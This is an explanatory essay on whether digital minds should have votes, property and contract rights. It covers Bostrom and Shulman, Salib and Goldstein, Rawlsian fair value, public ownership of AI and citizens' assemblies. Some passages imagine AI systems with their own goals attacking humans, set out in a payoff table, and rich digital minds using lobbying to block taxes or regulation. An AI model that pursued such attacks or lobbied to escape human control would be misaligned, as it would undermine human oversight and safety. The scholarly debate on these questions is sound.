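A community that admits digital minds as members must still decide whether to give them the same political rights as humans. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest that digital minds could be the moral equals of humans and still have different rights. They offer this idea tentatively and do not endorse it.

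### Equal moral status without identical rights

Bostrom and Shulman start from two principles against discrimination. If two beings have the same abilities and conscious experience, neither what they are made of nor how they came to exist gives one a higher moral status. An accurate emulation of the bus driver's brain would therefore matter as much as the bus driver.

Equal status does not always require equal treatment. A doctor with one dose of a life-saving drug might give it to a young patient, who has more years to gain, without thinking that an older patient matters less. Parents may also do more for their own child than for a stranger's.

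These examples concern who gets help, though, and the older patient still has the same vote as the younger one. For political rights, Bostrom and Shulman rely on the more practical argument that a familiar right can have very different effects when its holder has superhuman powers. Freedom to reproduce lets a human couple raise a few children, but it might let a digital mind fill a data centre with copies of itself. They think even freedom of thought might need limits, because a powerful enough mind could create conscious beings in its thoughts and mistreat them.

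### Superhuman speech and campaign finance

Freedom of speech is the most important right for very rich or very able digital members. Bostrom and Shulman compare limits on superhuman speech to campaign finance laws, which may restrict the speech of billionaires and corporations. A billionaire under a spending cap can still express any opinion, but can't buy unlimited airtime for it.

The comparison works well for money, since a community that already caps everyone's political spending at $10,000 a year needs no special rule for its 1,000 digital members. But it would have to watch for coordination. Bostrom and Shulman warn that campaign finance laws rest on the assumption that people are fairly bad at acting together, and copies with identical goals might be very good at it.

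The comparison with spending caps is weaker for limits on ability. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that humans might deal with extremely persuasive AI systems only through special interfaces, or with the help of a "guardian" AI that checks what the other system tells them. Governments might also restrict the most persuasive systems until people had better defences. A billionaire who reaches a spending cap can still make his best argument to anyone who will listen, but a digital mind that must speak through a filter may not be able to.

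Comparing superhuman speech to a billionaire's advertising also raises the dispute over campaign finance. A Canadian judge might find the comparison helpful, but the US Supreme Court does not let governments restrict rich speakers to equalise influence. An American court could accept the comparison and conclude that the government may restrict neither kind of speech.

### Votes and mass-produced minds

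Speech limits would not help if someone could manufacture voters. Bostrom and Shulman argue that if people could build loyal supporters for any cause in large numbers, a democracy would have to change the rule of one person, one vote or control who may create such minds.

The argument for different political rights depends on how reliably digital minds would vote as their creator wants, as well as on how many could be made. Human parents who wanted to outvote their neighbours would have to wait about 18 years for their children to vote, and the children might vote the other way. A rich candidate who lost an election by 50,000 votes could have 60,000 loyal digital supporters made in time for the next one. The candidate would be turning money directly into votes, without having to persuade anyone, as advertising must.

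Shulman and Bostrom's earlier paper describes what happens if a community does nothing. Digital minds could become an enormous majority, and ordinary democratic principles would then entitle them to control the government, including welfare payments and property rights. Humans would keep their savings only as long as that majority allowed it.

The paper gives examples of both remedies. A community could modify voting by making anyone who creates duplicates share their own voting power with them. It could regulate creation by issuing a limited number of permits, or by requiring a deposit large enough to meet the new mind's needs. Regulating creation seems fairer to existing minds, because each keeps a full vote. But it fails if someone breaks the rules and the copies are already running.

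Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the law might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, even if otherwise similar minds had full rights. The candidate would have little reason to make 60,000 supporters who could not vote.

Denying full votes to copies made to win an election would penalise the copies, who have done nothing wrong. Laws that denied inheritances to children born outside marriage also penalised children in order to discourage their parents, and many countries have repealed them. Bostrom and Shulman have a stronger reason, since giving the copies full votes would let whoever made them win the election. That reason would support excluding the copies from the next few elections more than excluding them permanently, particularly if they later developed opinions of their own.

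A community would need to choose its rules early, because copies could become a majority and vote down any later limit. The philosopher Mathias Risse thinks conscious AI may be decades or centuries away, or may never exist. Even so, Risse (2023) argues in *Brave New World* that people should consider how it would change political life before it is clearly coming.

### Property and contracts without a vote

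A society could also give AI systems economic rights and postpone political rights or withhold them altogether. Salib and Goldstein (2026) defend the economic rights in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, arguing that AI systems with human-level abilities and goals of their own should be able to own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them, as corporations already can. The aim is to protect humans, so the argument does not require the systems to be conscious.

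Salib and Goldstein model humans and AI systems as two players who can each attack the other or leave it alone. The numbers are only illustrative:

| | AI systems attack | AI systems leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI systems 0 |
| Humans leave AI systems alone | Humans 0, AI systems 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by keeping the peace. Contract rights change the game by making small trades possible. Each trade is worth only 3 to each side, but they can keep trading for as long as both survive. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have gained from a successful attack.

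This works only if humans still have something worth buying. Salib and Goldstein think human work could keep its value even if AI systems became better at everything, because an AI system might save scarce computer chips for more valuable tasks and pay humans to do the rest. They accept that the argument fails if humans and AI systems compete for the same scarce resource, such as energy.

Salib and Goldstein do not propose denying AI systems the vote, and say their theory makes "no strong prediction" about political rights. If politics mainly divides up money, whatever AI systems gain from voting comes from humans, and giving AI systems the vote does little to encourage peace. But if politics also decides how secure property is, an AI system without a vote might fear that a future government would tax away everything it owned. Salib and Goldstein reply that governments rarely do this to foreign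 companies or immigrants, who often lack political rights, because it would destroy the benefits of trading with them.

Salib and Goldstein's own example of the Portuguese Inquisition makes this less reassuring. The Inquisition seized the assets of rich merchants from families of Jewish converts, even though this damaged Portugal's trade and made foreign merchants reluctant to do business there. Salib and Goldstein cite the case to show why AI systems would need legal protection from violence, but it also shows that a state can ruin a profitable minority against its own economic interest.

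### Whether economic rights would create the wealth gap

At present, whatever an AI system earns belongs to its owner. Property rights would let digital minds keep their earnings and so become rich.

In *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, a companion article about economic growth, Salib and Goldstein accept that this could happen on a large scale. They argue that AI systems with economic rights would work harder and invent more than company-owned ones, much as free workers outperformed serfs. They imagine AI systems consuming half of all resources, and calculate that humans would still gain in the long run if faster growth made the economy more than twice as large as it would otherwise be.

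Suppose the economy would be worth $100 billion without AI rights, all of it going to humans, and $250 billion with them, split equally between humans and digital minds. Humans would get $125 billion with AI rights, 25% more than without them, but digital minds would go from owning nothing to having as much as all humans together. Because a person's political influence depends on what other people can spend, an arrangement that made every human richer could still take away the fair value of their political liberties.

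Salib and Goldstein would deal with inequality by taxing and redistributing large fortunes, whether humans or AI systems held them. This could work if the rich could not use their money to block the tax. Denying digital members the vote would do little to prevent that, because the 1,000 of them have only 0.1% of the votes but about 91% of the political money. If digital members are few and rich, the vote is the least dangerous political right they could have. The community would do more to protect the fair value of political liberties by letting them vote and capping their political spending.

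Limits on copying could make the wealth gap worse. Salib and Goldstein oppose giving AI systems a right to reproduce, because AI systems could quickly outnumber humans. But competition among copies might also hold digital wages down. A digital tax lawyer with no copies could charge far more than one with 10,000. A community that restricted copying to protect its elections might therefore have fewer digital members, each much richer.

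### What a mind loses without a vote

Bradley and Saad argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that denying political rights to a mind like an adult human's would probably wrong it. Emma, their imaginary emulation, lives under laws and economic rules she has no part in making. In their view, rational agents with her abilities have a significant interest in having a say in the arrangements that affect them. An owner who looked after Emma's welfare would not satisfy that interest.

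Emma also lacks property and contract rights, so her case does not directly show what is wrong with having economic rights alone. But the argument still applies, because a bank account would let her buy things under the existing rules without giving her any say in those rules.

Economic rights might even strengthen Emma's claim to a vote. Some democratic theorists think that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it, while others think that everyone who must obey it should. If Emma could sign contracts, a court could order her to keep them, so she would be subject to the law in a way that a tool is not. On the second view, giving her economic rights would therefore provide much of the argument for giving her political rights too.

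Companies also have to obey the law, and few people want to give them votes. A defender of the second view therefore needs a further condition, such as the ability to judge whether a law is legitimate. A company has that ability only through the people who run it, but a digital mind with its own sense of justice would have it independently.

Engineers might try to avoid the problem by building digital minds that do not want political power. Shulman and Bostrom consider creating a large majority of contented digital minds that would support special protections for humans. They compare these protections to those for other minorities with expensive needs, such as the elderly, but recognise that engineering someone's consent might be wrong.

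Bradley and Saad are more sceptical. They think consent is a poor justification for harmful treatment when those who benefit from the treatment also designed the wish to consent. They also think a digital mind should be able to reflect on its values and change them. If Emma later decided she wanted a vote, her earlier contentment would be no reason to deny her one.

The plan also has a political problem. A majority of minds engineered to protect humans would be a mass-produced electorate that reliably supports a cause, and Bostrom and Shulman think one person, one vote cannot work with such an electorate. Humans disagree about what is good for humans, and whoever designed the new voters could settle the disagreement.

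### The danger of a digital caste

Bostrom and Shulman think the most important purpose of their non-discrimination principles is to prevent digital minds from becoming an "abused subordinate caste". Unequal political rights could gradually create such a caste. If digital minds cannot vote, legislators lose little by ignoring them, and may allow employers to work them without pay or erase them when a newer version appears. The minds would then be even less able to demand political rights.

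Denying the vote to all digital minds would do the most harm to the poorest, who could not afford lobbyists. It would also encourage the richest to spend more on lobbying, because they would have no other way to defend themselves.

Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. They consider the reply that communities may favour their own members, as states do when they help poor citizens more than poorer foreigners. But digital minds might work as our administrators, advisers and personal assistants, and have closer ties to us than humans on the other side of the world do, in which case the reply would be a reason to include them.

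Rawls would allow Mill's extra votes only if the people with fewer votes would accept the arrangement for the sake of their other liberties. This condition can help separate acceptable inequalities from caste. A lineage (an original digital mind and all its copies) might accept a limit on its combined votes because, without such limits, a rival lineage could copy itself into a majority and take away everyone else's freedom. It is much harder to see why a digital mind would accept having no vote at all.

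### Rules based on what a mind can do

Shulman and Bostrom suggest testing any rule that treats digital minds differently by asking whether we would accept the same rule for humans with the same powers. They argue that if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would limit how many babies each person could make. So a similar limit on digital minds need not depend on prejudice against machines.

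Suppose a human voter named Maria has her brain emulated before she dies, and the emulation continues her life on a computer. Bostrom and Shulman think a person could survive this. A law against voting by digital minds would take away Maria's vote once she became a digital mind, although her memories, opinions and concern for the community had not changed. A law that applied only to copying would not affect her vote until she made a copy.

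| Rule | Would we accept it for humans with the same powers? |
|---|---|
| No digital mind may vote | It does not apply to them |
| Anyone who makes copies of themselves must share one vote with the copies | Probably |
| Nobody may spend more than $10,000 a year on politics | Yes, if we accept spending caps at all |
| Nobody with superhuman powers of persuasion may address voters directly | Unclear |

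The persuasion rule is the hardest to judge. Democracies do not silence gifted speakers, and Rawls did not treat differences in talent as unfair. A supporter of the rule could reply that no human has ever been persuasive enough to raise the problem. If so, we have little experience to help us decide how to treat a human who could talk almost anyone into almost anything.

A rule can be neutrally worded and still discriminate. Officials in the American South used literacy tests, which seemed to apply to everyone, to stop Black citizens from voting. A rule about copying would in practice affect only digital minds, so they might reasonably suspect the same motive. The rule has a better defence than literacy tests had, because voting 1,000 times weakens other people's votes and being unable to read does not. But this defence covers only minds that have made copies. A mind that could copy itself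 but never has should keep its full vote, just as a billionaire who spends nothing on politics does not break a spending cap.

Rules of this kind are also easier to apply than rules about consciousness. An election agency could more easily find out whether a digital member had spent over $10,000 than whether it was conscious. *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement* (2026) warns that people may disagree deeply and persistently about whether any AI system is conscious, partly because some will form emotional bonds with AI while others find the idea of a conscious AI absurd.

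Abilities are a less reliable guide to who should have rights at all. *Prudential rights for strategically capable AI* argues that the more urgent question may be when it becomes too risky to treat a capable AI system as a mere tool, even if we doubt that it has moral status. That risk might be a good reason to bargain with a dangerous system, but it gives us no reason to grant rights to a harmless digital mind that could suffer. Shulman and Bostrom make a similar complaint about theories that weigh interests by bargaining power, which they think come close to "might makes right". A rule based on abilities can fairly limit how much a digital member spends or how many votes its copies cast, but a digital mind's claim to membership has to rest on its interests or its sense of justice.

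## Changing ownership or the stakes of politics instead of capping influence

A cap on political spending works only if the community can enforce it, and rich people have strong reasons to look for ways around it. A donor barred from giving a candidate $500,000 may be able to give it to the candidate's party, and a digital mind that isn't allowed to run political ads might manage a company that is. Some philosophers would therefore spread the ownership of wealth, so that nobody has a fortune to spend on politics. A rival approach would reduce what governments can give and take away, so that influence over them is worth less.

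### Why Rawls rejected welfare-state capitalism

Many readers took *A Theory of Justice* for a defence of the welfare state, in which private owners hold the land, banks and factories and the government provides a safety net. Rawls later rejected this reading. Edmundson explains that Rawls compared five kinds of economy and quickly dismissed laissez-faire capitalism and central planning, because neither is meant to satisfy his principles of justice.

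Welfare-state capitalism protects equal political rights, but it sets no limit on wealth gaps and does not try to guarantee their fair value. Rawls also thought that people living on the safety net would come to seem like dependents instead of partners in a shared enterprise.

That left two systems. In a property-owning democracy, individuals own the means of production, but the state keeps ownership widely spread, for example by taxing inheritances and paying for education. Under liberal socialism, the public owns the main means of production, while firms still compete in markets and citizens keep their personal property and basic liberties. Edmundson takes "main" to mean the "commanding heights" of the economy, Lenin's phrase for assets such as transport, so a family bakery could stay private. Rawls thought the choice between the two systems should depend on a country's history and traditions.

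### Edmundson's argument for public ownership

Edmundson argues that fair value requires liberal socialism. Public funding for parties and limits on spending are meant to stop wealth and political power from reinforcing each other, but the rich can influence the legislators who write these rules and the judges who interpret them. Edmundson cites the American rulings from *Buckley* to *McCutcheon* as an example of judges undoing such protections.

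He concludes that a constitution must settle who owns the main means of production before ordinary politics begins. A property-owning democracy leaves too much to the legislature, where people already know what they stand to gain. Keeping private holdings equal would also require restricting sales, loans and gifts, perhaps through a bureaucracy so large that it threatened the fair value of political liberties.

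Public ownership also helps with the problem of measuring influence, because it is easier for anyone to find out whether the public owns a factory than whether a factory owner has too much political influence. Public ownership doesn't require equal incomes, since control of an asset is separate from the income it produces.

Edmundson is right that the people a spending rule restrains may help to write it. But a constitution also needs judges to interpret it and officials to carry it out. An official who runs every bank has far more influence than a bus driver, even though the public owns the banks. Rawls thought politicians under liberal socialism would need protection from bureaucratic power. In *The Demands of Democratic Ownership*, Thomas (2017) questions the case for abandoning Rawls's neutrality and offers another interpretation of property-owning democracy.

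### If computers were the main productive assets

People can own particular AI models and the computers that run them, though not the mathematical methods behind them. In *Collective ownership of AI*, Furendal (2024) notes that the cost of training a leading Google model rose from an estimated $900 in 2017 to about $190 million in 2023. Such systems look much like Edmundson's commanding heights if only a few companies can afford them and most of the economy depends on them.

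Furendal considers several reasons for collective ownership. One is that AI companies have profited from text and images that humanity produced together, but a tax-funded basic income might compensate people for that. He finds the argument from political power more compelling. Even without lobbying, a company that can move its investment abroad may stop a government from raising taxes. If owners are powerful enough to defeat taxes and regulation, the public may need votes inside the companies.

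Huang and Manning, in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, prefer a version of property-owning democracy. They would spread skills, computing power and shares in AI before the largest fortunes form, because by the time a country needs heavy redistribution, the owners may be able to block it. Their proposals include a basic allocation of computing power for each citizen and a national fund like Norway's, which receives the proceeds of a 78% tax on oil. They present Rawls as ranking property-owning democracy above socialism as well, which is hard to reconcile with the neutrality that Edmundson describes.

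In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to transfer half the shares of the largest American AI companies to a public fund. According to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the bill would apply to companies with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares. The fund would be worth about $7 trillion and pay out 5% a year, enough for more than $1,000 per person. According to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026), the Congressional Research Service warned that companies or shareholders could challenge the transfer as unconstitutional.

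The bill would give the public both income and control, but seven commissioners, not the public itself, would exercise that control. Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) argues from the left that elites can keep control of AI even after the state takes ownership. OpenAI and Anthropic have themselves proposed public funds with stakes in AI, and Zuckerman's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (2026) suggests that such companies may want insurance against regulation. A government that relied partly on AI profits for revenue would have a reason to regulate AI companies less strictly.

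If AI systems are the main productive assets and some of them are members of the community, public ownership of those members would be slavery, a problem that does not arise with railways or oil fields. The public could own the data centres instead, but a digital member needs hardware to think. Rawls made personal property a basic right because people need it for independence and self-respect. By the same reasoning, a digital member should own the hardware it runs on, or have a lease that the government cannot cancel. The public could still own the much larger stock of machines used to earn money for someone else.

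### Freiman on means and motives

Freiman (2012), in *Equal Political Liberties*, argues that taxing the rich to protect political equality may backfire. People need both the means and a motive to capture political power for private gain. The rich could buy far more combs than everyone else but don't, because they have no use for them. Taxes that narrow wealth gaps reduce the means of capturing power but also increase the motive.

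Suppose a government taxes someone $100,000 a year. An exemption is worth up to $100,000, so paying a lobbyist $150,000 to get one makes no sense. If the tax doubles, the exemption is worth up to $200,000, and the lobbyist's fee can be worth paying. Freiman compares this to a bar where customers tip the bartender in return for free drinks. The owner would be foolish to respond by raising the price of a drink from $5 to $10, because a $7 tip would then save the customer money.

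High taxes also make business less rewarding compared with politics, so ambitious people may put more effort into seeking political favours. Freiman adds that Rawls compared economic systems on the assumption that citizens act justly. Citizens who act justly would not use their wealth to capture the government, so these taxes would be unnecessary. If some citizens are unjust, the taxes may not survive their lobbying.

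That last argument is incomplete, because a tax weakened by loopholes can still leave the rich with less to spend. The table below shows how means and motive might interact. In it, a digital member earns $1 million a year and lobbies only for a one-year tax exemption, using only its after-tax income.

| Tax rate | Value of an exemption | Money left after tax | Most it would spend on lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|
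| 10% | $100,000 | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 90% | $900,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

Freiman's worry is justified when the tax rises from 10% to 50%, but a further rise to 90% reduces lobbying because the member runs out of money. Savings or loans would weaken this effect, since a member could spend more than a year's income. Freiman says that only social science can settle which effect is larger. He does not discuss spending caps in detail or argue for a minimal state, but his reasoning supports people who want governments to have less to hand out.

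Most of his examples are special favours, such as oil subsidies, protection for large farms and tax loopholes. A constitution could forbid these and still allow high taxes and good public schools. This would remove many of the benefits that individual companies seek, though the rich as a group could still campaign for a lower tax rate.

### Private power and economic liberty

Shrinking the government more generally would leave private power unchecked. Employers cannot lobby to weaken labour law if there is none, but they can then set whatever terms they like. Workers can usually change employers more easily than countries, which gives them some protection, but not if a few digital members own the computers that every business needs. The company in Furendal's example that threatens to leave would also still have power over a small government, which might need its investment even more.

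The philosopher John Tomasi offers a different defence of limited government in *Free Market Fairness* (2012). He argues that the freedom to own and run a business deserves the same protection as freedom of religion or the vote. His example is Amy, a college dropout who works as a pet groomer, saves money, gets a loan and opens her own shop. Building the business is central to her idea of a good life, so she needs the right to own productive property. If Tomasi is right, a government may not sacrifice that right for economic equality.

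Rawls thought people could develop their moral powers without a basic right to own means of production. Tomasi's example of Amy, a shop owner, is a persuasive defence of small businesses, but Edmundson's liberal socialism would let her keep her shop. Tomasi would need a different example to show that someone's idea of a good life requires owning a national network of data centres.

Layman (2016), in *The Fair Value of Economic Liberty*, accepts Tomasi's premise but draws the opposite conclusion. He imagines Andy, who is as talented and hard-working as Amy but has inherited several million dollars. While Amy is still saving, Andy opens a chain of luxurious pet spas and takes most of the customers. They have the same economic rights, but his wealth makes her rights less useful. Layman argues that if economic liberties are as basic as political ones, and wealth can crowd people out of both,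 then both need a guarantee of fair value. Guaranteeing it would require more redistribution than the United States has now.

Layman is sympathetic to the view that Amy needs only enough economic opportunity, not as much as Andy, but he thinks an unregulated market could not secure even that. He imagines that American slavery had survived and slave owners had become generous, letting slaves keep much of what they earned and invest it freely. The slaves would still be wronged, because everything they had would depend on their owners' goodwill. An employee who can resign is in a much better position than a slave, but Layman's point about dependence still applies to a society where a few owners could cut off everyone else's living but choose not to.

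Layman's argument makes Tomasi's position hard to hold in a community with very rich digital members, who could do to every trade what Andy does to pet grooming. The argument also supports protecting digital members from the state. A digital mind that ran on government computers and could lose them at any time would be as dependent as the slaves in Layman's argument, however generous the government was.

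### What the remedies would do to 1,000 rich digital members

Suppose that in the community of one million humans and 1,000 digital members, each digital member gets $900,000 of its $1 million from owning computing hardware and $100,000 from work. Suppose also that the humans own no hardware, and that a public fund divides the income from the hardware equally among all members. The table shows what each member could then spend on politics.

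| Ownership | Each human | Each digital member | Digital share of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $100 | $1 million | about 91% |
| The public owns half the hardware | about $550 | about $550,000 | about 50% |
| The public owns all the hardware | about $1,000 | about $101,000 | about 9% |
| Everyone has an equal share of all income | about $1,100 | about $1,100 | about 0.1% |

A transfer on the scale of Sanders's bill would leave the digital members with half the political money. Even full public ownership would leave each of them with about 100 times as much as a human, because they would still earn more from work. The real gap would probably be wider, since many humans would spend their new income on rent.

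The digital members would lose about 45% of their income if the public took half the hardware, about 90% if it took all the hardware, and nearly all their income under an equal split. A spending cap of $10,000 would also reduce their share of political money to about 9%, while letting them keep the rest of their income for other purposes.

Public ownership would require the government to find and value the hardware and stop owners from moving it. Sanders's bill would make buyers report AI purchases of more than $25 million and would apply special rules to companies that move offshore. But data centres are hard to hide, and a digital member that fled to foreign servers would have to leave its machines behind.

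Keeping ownership spread among private individuals would be harder. Inheritance taxes break up human fortunes when their owners die, but a digital mind might never die. If a digital accountant and a human accountant started with equal wealth, and the first saved $70,000 a year while the second saved $10,000, they would be $600,000 apart after ten years, even without interest. The community would have to tax wealth regularly instead of waiting for an inheritance.

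Reducing the stakes of politics would do little harm to the digital members. They would lose any special favours and might pay lower taxes, while humans could lose the public services those taxes fund. The digital members would also keep their billion dollars, so this remedy works only if they have no strong reason to spend it on politics. They probably would have one as long as the state decides whether they may own property, copy themselves or vote, because those decisions could matter more to them than any tax.

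Both remedies also face the political pressure that makes spending caps unreliable. With 91% of the political money, the digital members could campaign to bring back subsidies or to stop a transfer of their hardware. They would fight much harder against losing 90% of their income than against a $10,000 spending cap. Spreading ownership is therefore most plausible before such fortunes exist, which is when Huang and Manning propose doing it. After that, a community too weak to enforce a cap would probably also be too weak to take the hardware.

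## Giving decisions to citizens chosen by lot

Spending caps and wider ownership are meant to stop wealth from deciding elections. Sortition, or choice by lot, would replace elections, so there would be no candidates to buy advertisements for. Ancient Athens filled most of its public offices this way, and many countries still choose trial juries by lot.

### How a citizens' assembly works

The usual modern form is the citizens' assembly, a temporary body of perhaps 100 people who study one question and recommend what the government should do. Organisers first invite a large random sample of the public. Most people ignore the invitation or refuse, so they hold a second draw among those who accept. This draw is stratified, meaning it uses quotas for characteristics such as age, sex, region and education to make the final group resemble the population. For Britain's 2020 climate assembly, the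 organisers wrote to 30,000 households. About 1,750 people volunteered, and the organisers selected 110 of them in the second draw.

France recruited people for its climate convention by telephone. Sylvain Burquier, a marketing manager in Paris, at first thought the call was a joke, according to Grist.

Members usually meet over several weekends. They question experts and discuss the evidence in small groups, with facilitators who are supposed to keep the discussion fair without taking sides. They then draft recommendations and vote on them. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and a leading advocate of sortition, says that organisers pay the members and cover costs such as childcare. In *Think You Can Do Better Than Our Politicians?*, she reports that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has documented close to 800 such bodies, and almost all of them could only advise.

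### Removing campaigns to remove campaign money

In *Lottocracy* (2024), the philosopher Alexander Guerrero proposes replacing elected legislatures with 20 legislatures of 450 randomly chosen members. Each legislature would handle one area of policy, such as trade or health care. Members would serve for three years, with a third leaving each year. Service would be voluntary, but the pay would be at least $100,000 a year, according to a critical review in Boston Review.

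Guerrero thinks wealthy interests capture elected politicians because voters know too little about policy to notice. A legislator can give an oil company a tax break without losing many votes, and the company can help pay for the next campaign. Campaign finance reform would leave voters just as uninformed. Under a lottery, nobody could groom or fund a candidate, and legislators who never faced re-election would not need donors. Gastil and Wright, who also favour choosing some legislators by lot, add that private money will always get into campaigns because so much is at stake.

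In *Ensuring Fair Value*, Scott connects this argument to Rawls, whose guarantee covers the chance to hold office as well as to influence those who do. A lottery would give the bus driver and the car dealer the same chance of a seat. An election would favour people with well-known friends or a friendly newspaper, even under strict spending caps, and Rawls would not let a government control what newspapers publish.

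Scott's lottery equalises more than Rawls asked for. Rawls wanted equal chances among people who are similarly able and motivated, but a lottery gives someone who dislikes politics the same chance of a seat as someone who has prepared for office for years. It therefore also removes any advantage that superior ability would give a digital member in winning a seat.

Even with a lottery, the digital members could spend money on shaping public opinion before the draw, so that whoever was chosen would already be persuaded. Scott replies that influencing a whole population this way would be difficult and extremely expensive. That may be reassuring about most human donors, but these digital members have ten times as much to spend on politics as all the humans together. In the community of one million humans and 1,000 digital members, their $1 billion comes to about $1,000 for every human.

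Wealthy digital minds could also wait for the draw and then spend their money on influencing the people chosen. With $1 billion, they could spend $10 million on each member of a 100-person assembly. Equality by Lot's *A review of Lottocracy in the Journal of Sortition* (2024) warns of bribes, investment tips, and well-paid jobs for members or their relatives. Guerrero suggests safeguards against such rewards, but Boston Review's critic asks why the same safeguards wouldn't work for elected politicians. If they would, a lottery's only special advantage is that it removes campaigns.

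### Juries that check officials

In *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, the political scientist Samuel Bagg agrees that lotteries can resist capture by the rich, but thinks a legislature is the wrong place for them. Because laws affect one another, he argues, members would need years of training to judge them independently. Lobbyists could cultivate members who served that long, as they do politicians, while members who served only a few months would depend on whoever wrote their briefings. Giving each legislature a single topic would not solve the problem, because someone would still have to decide how to divide money and attention among the topics.

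Bagg would instead use citizens chosen by lot to check particular decisions for signs of capture. A "citizen oversight jury" would meet for a few days or weeks, and service would be compulsory. Jurors would hear opposing advocates and answer a narrow question, such as whether a regulator had favoured a company at the public's expense. An outside group could appeal to the jury, or the law could require a review of every defence contract above a certain value. The jury might overturn the decision or send it to judges for further review.

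Random selection would protect the jury in three ways. A company cannot influence who serves on it, and jurors, unlike regulators, are not hoping for a job in the industry. They are also less likely to share the assumptions of a political class. Someone could still bribe them, but Bagg thinks the police can deal with cash bribes more easily than with unspoken promises of a future career.

Suppose a regulator lets one digital member buy three of the community's four data-centre companies, and the fourth appeals to a jury chosen by lot. The buyer has no time to build relationships with the jurors and no way to advance their careers, but it may still argue its case far better than its opponent. Bagg mentions paying the costs of successful challengers, which would narrow the gap in money but perhaps not in skill.

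The jury would also have to apply existing law, so it could do nothing about such purchases if the digital members had already persuaded the legislature to permit them. Bagg's proposal is easier to defend than Guerrero's because it requires less of the people chosen, but for the same reason it leaves elections and campaign money largely as they are.

### What happened to real assemblies' recommendations

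Ireland has the best-known successes. Its Convention on the Constitution, which first met in 2012, had 66 citizens chosen by lot, 33 politicians and a chair. It recommended allowing same-sex marriage, which 62% of voters approved in a 2015 referendum. A later assembly of 99 citizens and a judge recommended legalising abortion, and in 2018 about 66% of voters voted to remove the constitutional ban.

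A later attempt to change the constitution on an assembly's recommendations failed. Another assembly had proposed new wording on the family and on care, but the government put its own version to the voters in March 2024. About 68% voted against the family amendment and about 74% against the care amendment. Irish assemblies have helped politicians take up questions they had avoided, but each of these changes also needed a government willing to hold a referendum. Referendums involve campaigns, which again give people a reason to spend money on influencing voters.

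Bagg argues that a lottery is so simple and transparent that cheating is difficult. Recruitment is less transparent than the draw. In 2018 Ireland's assembly had to remove seven new members because a recruiter had found them through personal contacts instead of at random. The seven had joined after the assembly voted on abortion.

The French climate convention had a larger task. The prime minister asked its 150 citizens how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. They met for seven three-day sessions between October 2019 and June 2020 (Giraudet 2023, *The French Citizens' Convention for Climate*) and produced 149 proposals.

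President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass the proposals on "without filter". He immediately rejected three, and ministers and legislators later weakened or dropped many others. In February 2021 the members gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. A second French convention, on the end of life, had about 185 members. In 2023 roughly three quarters of them supported some form of assisted dying. The National Assembly passed a bill to allow it in May 2025.

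Some places have made assemblies permanent. In Ostbelgien, the German-speaking part of Belgium, a council of 24 citizens has chosen topics for a series of assemblies since 2019. The regional parliament must debate the assemblies' recommendations and explain why it rejects any of them. Paris has had a standing assembly of 100 residents since 2021, and in 2024 the city council adopted measures on homelessness that the assembly had drafted. These bodies have more control over their agendas than the French conventions did, but elected politicians still make the final decision.

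This record gives little evidence about whether a powerful assembly could resist money. A company that dislikes an assembly's advice can lobby the government it advises, so the company has little reason to bribe the members. Pénigaud de Mourgues, who observed both French conventions, concludes in *The Oasis and the Mirage* that nobody yet knows whether legislators chosen by lot would be more or less open to lobbying than elected ones.

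### Who sets the agenda and writes the briefing

The French conventions provide better evidence about influence from organisers. Pénigaud de Mourgues found that members were very compliant towards the organisers and largely unaware of how much the organisers shaped their work. Facilitators were the real "masterminds" of the discussions and faced few checks. He also thinks members' judgements owed more to the information they received than to their discussions with one another. If so, whoever chooses the information has more power than anyone taking part in the discussions.

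An earlier study of the climate convention was more reassuring. Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues (2022), in *"Co-construction" in deliberative democracy*, found that the steering bodies contributed a good deal, but not so much that the citizens lost responsibility for the result. Pénigaud de Mourgues and Landemore were among its many authors. Landemore also helped to guide the end-of-life convention and is deeply involved in a new citizens' assembly in Connecticut (Equality by Lot, 2026). People who help to run assemblies know them well, but outsiders need to check their favourable judgements.

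A critic in Boston Review expects the rich to try mainly to influence the agenda. Under Guerrero's scheme, advocacy groups and citizens' groups would propose policies, and the legislators chosen by lot would decide which to consider. Few ordinary people would have time to write a proposal for a legislature that handles water quality, but a company facing stricter rules could submit dozens, partly to distract the legislators from the rules it feared.

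Advocates of sortition have several answers. Guerrero would draw experts at random from a large database. Landemore would let members help choose the experts. Ostbelgien lets citizens chosen by lot set the agenda, and Bagg's juries would hear openly partisan advocates instead of a supposedly neutral briefing. Terra Nova's *Citizen's Climate Convention* (2020) defends a strong role for experts because members who hear too little from them may be badly informed. Scott points out that elected legislators depend on experts and lobbyists too. But legislators usually have parties, staff and years of practice to help them resist.

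Digital members would make these safeguards harder to maintain. A database of tax economists might contain 500 humans and 5,000 copies of one digital economist. A random draw would then select a copy of that economist about ten times out of eleven, unless the organisers counted all the copies as one. Rich digital members could also pay for the research that human experts cite. Bagg's adversarial method would probably work best under these conditions, because jurors would at least know whose case each advocate was making.

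### The people who are not chosen

Cristina Lafont and Nadia Urbinati, two political theorists, object to lotteries even if nobody manipulates them. In *The Lottocratic Mentality* (2024), they argue that an equal chance of ruling is different from political equality. Voters choose between parties and programmes, and so jointly limit what their representatives may do. Under a lottery, a few people make the laws as they see fit and everyone else must obey. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020), Lafont calls this "blind deference" because citizens must accept other people's judgements without any control over them.

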